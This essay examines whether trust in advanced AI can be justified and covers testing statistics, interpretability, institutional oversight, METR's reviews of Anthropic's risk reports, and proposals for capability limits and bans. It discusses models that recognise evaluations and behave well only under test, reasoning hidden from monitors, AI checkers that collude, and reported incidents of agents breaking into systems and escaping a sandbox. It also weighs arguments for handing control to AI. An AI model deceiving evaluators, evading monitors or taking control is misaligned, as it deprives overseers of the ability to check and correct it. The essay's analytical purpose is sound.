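An electricity company could gain 10 by letting an AI system run its network. If engineers can take over within minutes, an untrustworthy system might lose the company 10, so the system is worth using if p, the probability that it is trustworthy, is above 50 percent. If nobody could take over, the loss might be 10,000, and p would have to be above 99.9 percent. The company would then need far better evidence about the same system, and would need it in advance, because it could no longer rely on engineers to intervene and learn from the system's mistakes.

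The people who decide to trust a machine may not be the ones who suffer if that trust is misplaced. Jacovi and colleagues note that when an AI system scores loan applications, the loan officer risks a customer who doesn't repay, while the applicant risks an unfair refusal. The bank can have good reasons to trust the system that don't apply to the applicant. Similarly, a company that gave up the power to stop a very capable machine would accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

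### What 3,000 clean trials show

A track record is the most familiar reason for trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) reports experimental evidence that people trust an AI model more when they see that it is accurate, but are generally unlikely to trust it more just because they are told it is accurate. It is sensible to discount sellers' claims, but even a long track record provides less evidence about rare failures than it seems to.

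Suppose testers give a machine 3,000 tasks and it completes all of them safely. If the trials are independent and the machine fails with probability f each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If a machine passes them all, testers can rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. Over a million uses, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures.

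That is an upper limit, and the real number may well be lower. Someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would expect about 333 failures in a million uses after seeing the same results. But testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million, and three billion to lower it to one in a billion. This may be feasible for a program that sorts email, but testers can't use it to show that a machine will never cause a disaster people can't recover from, because a single failed trial could be that disaster.

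### Whether the trials resemble real use

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Jacovi and colleagues say that a test can justify trust only if its cases represent those the system will meet later, conditions don't change much, and a good score means that the system can keep its contract. The new drug violated the second requirement. Independence can fail too, because a million copies of one model share the same faults. If something in the news triggers a fault, all the copies could fail on the same day.

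These problems would arise even if the machine had no idea it was being tested, but today's models often suspect that they are. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

To see why this matters, suppose engineers start with three theories about a model. They give a probability of 60 percent to its being safe, and 30 percent to its being careless, in which case it fails once in 100 tasks. The remaining 10 percent is for a deceptive model that always recognises a test and behaves perfectly until the test is over. The model then passes 3,000 trials:

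| Theory | Probability before | Chance of 3,000 clean trials | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 100% | 86% |
| Careless | 30% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The trials almost rule out carelessness, so the engineers should now think it more likely that the model is safe, but also more likely that it is deceptive. Another 3,000 trials of the same kind would not change either probability.

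The figure of 96 percent doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test, and models sometimes behave better in real use than in tests. We also need to know how often the model suspected a test during real work. If it did so just as often, its suspicion would be useless for telling tests from real work, but if it did so in only 4 percent of real cases, it could tell them apart very well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

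### Understanding how the machine works

People can also trust a machine because they understand how it reaches its decisions. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to believing a doctor who cites respectable studies, whereas relying on a track record is like believing one who has made many correct diagnoses. The advantage of understanding is that it might let people tell the safe model from the deceptive one without waiting for either to fail.

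Transparency justifies trust only if people can follow the machine's actual reasoning and that reasoning matches what they already consider good reasoning. Almost anyone can follow a small decision tree. But someone who knows nothing about kidney disease could follow every branch of a tree that diagnoses it without knowing whether the diagnosis was sound. Everyone would be in that position with a machine that reasoned far better than any human expert. People might still recognise some reasons for distrust, such as signs that the machine was working out how to mislead its supervisors, even if they couldn't understand the rest of its plan.

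An explanation can also create trust that it doesn't justify. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that people tend to trust AI systems more when they can see the inner logic, and a convincing but false account of that logic might have the same effect. One of the main ways to understand current models is to read the text they write as they reason. The UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

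### Trusting institutions instead

Most people who take a prescribed drug have neither tested it nor studied its chemistry. As *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) observes, they trust their doctor, the manufacturer and the system of controls around them. Manzini and colleagues mention philosophers who would call this "confidence", because it rests on outside rules and checks instead of beliefs about anyone's motives. Manzini and colleagues recommend gathering evidence about an AI assistant's design, its developer's practices, and third-party oversight. In *AI, Security, and Trust* (2025), Schneier argues that people have to trust both that AI companies won't manipulate them and that nobody has hacked the systems. He argues that both kinds of trust require government regulation.

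The institutions for AI are much weaker than those for medicines. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the existing risk-management practices. It hopes to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Even a company that looks for its own mistakes can miss them for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic had to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its automated classifiers.

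Institutions also raise the question of who needs to have the evidence. Some philosophers hold that people's trust is justified only if they have access to the reasons for it. Others think it is enough that a reliable process produced the trust, even if people couldn't explain that process. Most patients are justified in taking their medicine only on the second view. But the process then has to meet a high standard. Readers of the heavily redacted assessment that METR published in November 2026, for example, could see its conclusion about Anthropic's research but had to take METR's word that the evidence supported it.

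### A belief that was probably true but poorly justified

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report shows how a belief can be plausible but poorly supported. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment.

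Anthropic offered four arguments for the second of these claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. It worded none of them as making hidden misalignment more than "unlikely", but held that together they made it "very unlikely". Arguments can add up like this if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each one alone divides the odds of hidden misalignment by 3. Four independent arguments would divide them by 81, but four that all relied on models being unable to hide their aims might do little better than one.

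Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

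This is close to the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose. If the same methods might have led to a finding of low risk even when the risk was higher, the report is weak evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true. The reason METR did accept is also temporary, because limited capabilities protect people only until the models improve. The limits are also getting harder to find. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities from those tests alone. It still judged from the available evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

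The October review also has limits. It was fairly lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's feedback.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, published in February, which rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, after seeing far more internal data, METR agreed that the equivalent risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

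Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The critical reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't kept METR quiet. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can tell the public that a safety case is weak but can't stop a company from acting on it.

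### Would proof make trust unnecessary?

If trust means accepting vulnerability, people might not need to trust a machine proven to behave well. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that, in general, people don't need to trust someone whose actions are guaranteed. Manzini and colleagues likewise say that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust.

This is partly a dispute about a word. If someone could guarantee that a machine would serve people's interests forever, it wouldn't matter whether we called their attitude trust, confidence or knowledge. A machine with no interests of its own would have no reason to feel insulted by repeated checks, as a friend might, so people lose nothing by replacing trust with evidence wherever they can.

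A proof changes what people have to trust. Of the four sources of evidence, only proof can cover cases nobody has thought to try, so a nurse using a verified drug pump can stop worrying that its software will exceed the flow limit. She still depends on the proof's assumptions being true in her hospital, which only tests, inspections and experience can show.

### Can AI check AI?

People already use AI to check other AI because there is far too much for them to read. The UK AI Security Institute says it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. When Anthropic looked for cases of Claude breaking into real systems, it first used an agentic search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Claude also did the close reading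 in the company's later, much larger search. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

Using one fallible AI system to check another isn't always circular, even though people seem to need a trustworthy system before they can find out whether a system is trustworthy. A laboratory can test one thermometer against another without knowing that either is perfect, as long as they wouldn't both go wrong in the same way.

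Suppose an AI agent fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and a second AI system checks everything it does but misses 10 percent of failures at random. Then 100 failures get through. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 come from a blind spot that both systems share, perhaps because the same company trained them on similar data:

One checker: 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 280
Two checkers with the same blind spot: 200 + 0.01 × 800 = 208

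Adding more checkers like these will never bring the number below 200. A checker with a different blind spot would help much more, even if it were less capable overall. The calculation is also too optimistic if the agent and its checkers are deceptive and prefer to help one another, because the checkers could then let through any failure they chose.

People can measure a checker's ordinary error rate by planting failures and counting how many it finds. For mathematical proofs they can do better, because a small program that people understand can check a proof whether or not they trust the AI system that wrote it. Neither method requires them to trust the checker in advance, so the reasoning isn't circular. But people can only plant the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the hardest to think of would be those that only a much more capable machine could commit.

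## Choices while no guarantee exists: limits, bans and giving up control

On 29 November 2026, the heads of the UK AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). People who accept this disagree about what to do. Some would stop building more capable machines until such methods exist, some would build them more slowly, and some would give up on lasting control.

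### Not building the machine

Novelists imagined a ban long before anyone could build the machines. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed all its recent machinery because a scholar persuaded people that machines were evolving and would one day dominate them. Even carrying a watch gets the traveller into trouble. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), religion forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and specially trained people do the work of computers. Russell notes that the ban in these books is a cultural imperative as well as a law. That makes it stronger than a law alone, because it can stop people from wanting to build the machines.

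Current proposals would ban much less. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction and argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. If MIRI's forecast is right, a halt is clearly justified, so most of its critics dispute the forecast.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it. The second condition matters because most people might not want a machine even if scientists agreed it was safe.

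These conditions don't restrict existing AI, but they would be hard to apply. AI systems are far better at some things than others, so a company could build one that surpassed everyone in mathematics and programming while people still disagreed about whether it was superintelligent. A regulator would probably need a measurable limit well below superintelligence, and the statement doesn't give one.

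A halt would also delay whatever good the machines could do. Russell has estimated the value of AI that gave everyone on Earth a standard of living that would be respectable in a developed country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, the gain is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. Starting ten years later would reduce that to about $8.3 quadrillion. If q is the chance of keeping control by building now, and r is the chance after a ten-year wait, the expected gains in quadrillions of dollars are:

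Build now: 13.5q
Wait ten years: 8.3r

If q is 50 percent, waiting is better only if it raises the chance above 81 percent. If q is already above about 61 percent, no improvement could justify the wait.

But this treats losing control as no worse than missing out on extra income. Suppose it would kill everyone, and we value each of 8 billion lives at $12.5 million, which is close to what US government departments use when they weigh safety rules. That adds $100 quadrillion to both lines for keeping control:

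Build now: 113.5q
Wait ten years: 108.3r

Now a wait that raises the chance from 50 percent to just over 52 percent is worthwhile. The calculation leaves out people who would die during those ten years of diseases AI might have cured, but it shows that the losses from waiting are a weak objection if the danger is extinction. A better objection is that waiting might not improve the chances, for instance if safety researchers need more capable models to study, or if less careful developers carry on.

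### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a course between halting AI development and racing ahead. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when AI companies would have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's more specific proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

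They write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a line Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The benevolent adviser whom nobody can check presents this problem. A limit would address it by keeping the adviser's work simple enough for people to check.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and gives the correct next word a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on for n words. Its perplexity is:

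Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they multiply to 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss because developers measure it after the first stage of training.

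Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the choice in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help its competitors. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

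A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Limiting computing power might still seem simpler.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and gave three reasons why perplexity is not enough. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports them in detail:

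- Perplexity misses what models learn later, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could change their training in ways that made the figure worse without making the model any weaker.
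- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much the first problem matters. Among models that anyone can download, he compared those built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models. At that rate, a limit on perplexity would stretch ten years of progress to about 19 years, with an uncertainty range of roughly 13 to 29. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies, which might improve other methods faster if they could no longer improve this one. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore slow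 progress, but it would not permanently keep machines within reach of human understanding.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant to control, but developers may struggle to measure it in a model that can hide its abilities.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in dismissing evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, since a limit that moves only when the evidence improves can still stop a company. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without outside checks, each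 company would judge its own safeguards and profit from judging them adequate. When an agent escaped from a training sandbox in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, a pause that it says had "a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop for a while, but the risk of losing ground to competitors gives it good reason not to stop alone.

### Governments that promise to keep control

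On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Security Institute's letter gave some grounds for his warning. It noted that companies already use AI to develop new models, and that OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

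*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

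The first guardrail is close to a statement of the control problem. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If people must always keep control and nobody knows how to guarantee it, developers should not build systems beyond the reach of those methods. None of Burnham's four guardrails includes that limit. Still, a shared principle could help governments agree on limits later, and the guardrail on independent checks would give them some of the information they need.

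*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals by members of the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

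Approval before release would come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were under evaluation at the time, and a company could use a model to build its successor without selling access to it. Evaluators inside the company could notice such dangers sooner. But American evaluators can't enter laboratories in other countries, so even the strictest of these bills would need agreements like the one Burnham wants.

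### Giving up lasting control

Mazzu (2024), in *Supertrust foundational alignment*, argues that all such efforts make things worse. He thinks permanent control over something vastly more intelligent is self-contradictory and probably impossible, and that trying to achieve it will teach AI to distrust humanity and see people as a threat. He also thinks every public warning about AI getting out of control reinforces this distrust. He would build mutual trust into AI from the start, treat superintelligence as humanity's child, and use only temporary controls, as good parents do.

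Part of this is plausible, because language models learn from human writing, and stories about people and machines as enemies might affect how they behave. Researchers can test that. But Mazzu assumes that a machine would resent control. The coffee robot resisted its off switch because it couldn't get the coffee while switched off, and friendlier words would not have changed that. It is also less risky for parents to give up control, because their children are human, grow up among other people, and can't take over the world if they turn out badly. Temporary controls would help only if people first had good evidence that removing them was safe, and they lack that evidence now.

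Other people would give up control because they expect a machine to rule well. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes how common this view has become among people who work on AI in San Francisco. They call it "handover": humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. One employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that handover was much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". A few people go further and would accept human extinction if something better took our place.

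The best argument for handing control to machines is that the alternative may be worse than today's democracy. If machines obey their owners, the choice could be between rule by a benevolent AI and rule by the few powerful people who own the machines. Human rulers have often started wars and persecuted minorities, and a benevolent machine would do neither.

A different argument is that keeping a machine under human command forever might be a kind of slavery, if the machine could suffer or had a life that mattered to it. Hardly anyone now thinks the Roman master in Wiener's comparison was entitled to own his clever Greek slave. Russell's design offers a partial answer, because obedience can't frustrate a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. But most people would object to breeding humans who wanted only to serve, even if those humans never complained.

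Nobody knows whether machines will have moral status. If they do, they may deserve decent treatment and some freedom, but that wouldn't entitle them to rule. People have moral status too, and laws still limit what they can do to one another. If it would be wrong to build such a machine and control it, and dangerous to build it without controlling it, people should avoid building it until they know how to do so acceptably.

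### The case for governing ourselves

Suppose a foreign power took over a badly run country and governed it so well that incomes rose, corruption fell and people lived longer. Many of its people would still want independence, and they could give good reasons. They never agreed to the arrangement, couldn't end it if the rulers changed, and want to decide for themselves what sort of country to live in.

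All of these reasons apply to handover. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover and how most of humanity could be said to have consented to it. A few people at one company might make the decision, yet it would bind everyone born afterwards. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI is benevolent, which Alexander assumes. People could not undo a handover, so they would need stronger evidence for it than for a decision they could reverse.

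Defenders of giving up control could reply that a benevolent AI would return power if people asked for it. If it reliably did, people would still have control and would only have delegated the work. Delegation is much easier to defend, provided people remain able to take the work back.

One drawback of self-government is that people with the final say will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. A city might reject a flood barrier that an AI recommended, and people might drown. But residents could still build the barrier afterwards and vote out whoever rejected it. If the machine had the final say and was wrong, residents could not overturn its decision or remove it from power.

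Humans could keep control over machines without sharing it widely. Altman wrote in April that superintelligence could leave power with a handful of companies, and that he would prefer it to be decentralised among people. Governments would have to ensure that it is in order to answer the argument for handing control to machines, because an election means little if one company commands machines that nobody else can resist.

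### A safe design that somebody doesn't use

Even if researchers solved every technical problem and published a design for a provably beneficial machine, somebody could still build a different one. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety catch from an AI system to take over the world and ends up destroying it instead. Somebody could likewise ignore a ban or a limit on capability.

Russell compares this to malware, the malicious software that criminals and governments use to break into computers. Security experts know a lot about writing safe programs, but that doesn't stop anyone from writing harmful ones. Copies cost almost nothing, the people responsible are hard to find, and defenders have to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. He calls the AI problem a "hugely magnified" version of this. Companies can usually restore their files from backups after an attack,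 but there is no equivalent way to restore human control once it is lost.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If ten developers could build a superintelligent machine, and each has a 99 percent chance of obeying the rules in any year, the chance that all of them obey is:

One year: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
Twenty years: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

With a thousand such developers, the chance would be about 0.004 percent in the first year alone. This assumes that developers act independently and that nobody catches a violation in time, so inspections could improve the odds greatly. Even so, enforcement will probably be much easier while only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. As computing becomes cheaper and methods spread, more people will be able to train them, and policing AI will become more like policing malware.

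Some inspection work has started. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. This could show whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement, but it depends on Anthropic's consent, and a developer that meant to cheat would refuse.

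Russell thinks companies might support strict standards early on, because one firm's disaster would damage the whole industry. Phone makers already automatically check apps against software standards, a small-scale version of what he has in mind. But he wants researchers to agree first on what a safe design looks like, so that governments know what to require. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives was "a total dereliction of duty" by governments, as Bove reports.

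Hardware that runs only software with a safety proof would make cheating harder, if nobody could build or buy other hardware. Russell suggests that if people find institutions that can deal with malware, they may be able to regulate AI by means less drastic than the bans in *Erewhon* and *Dune*.
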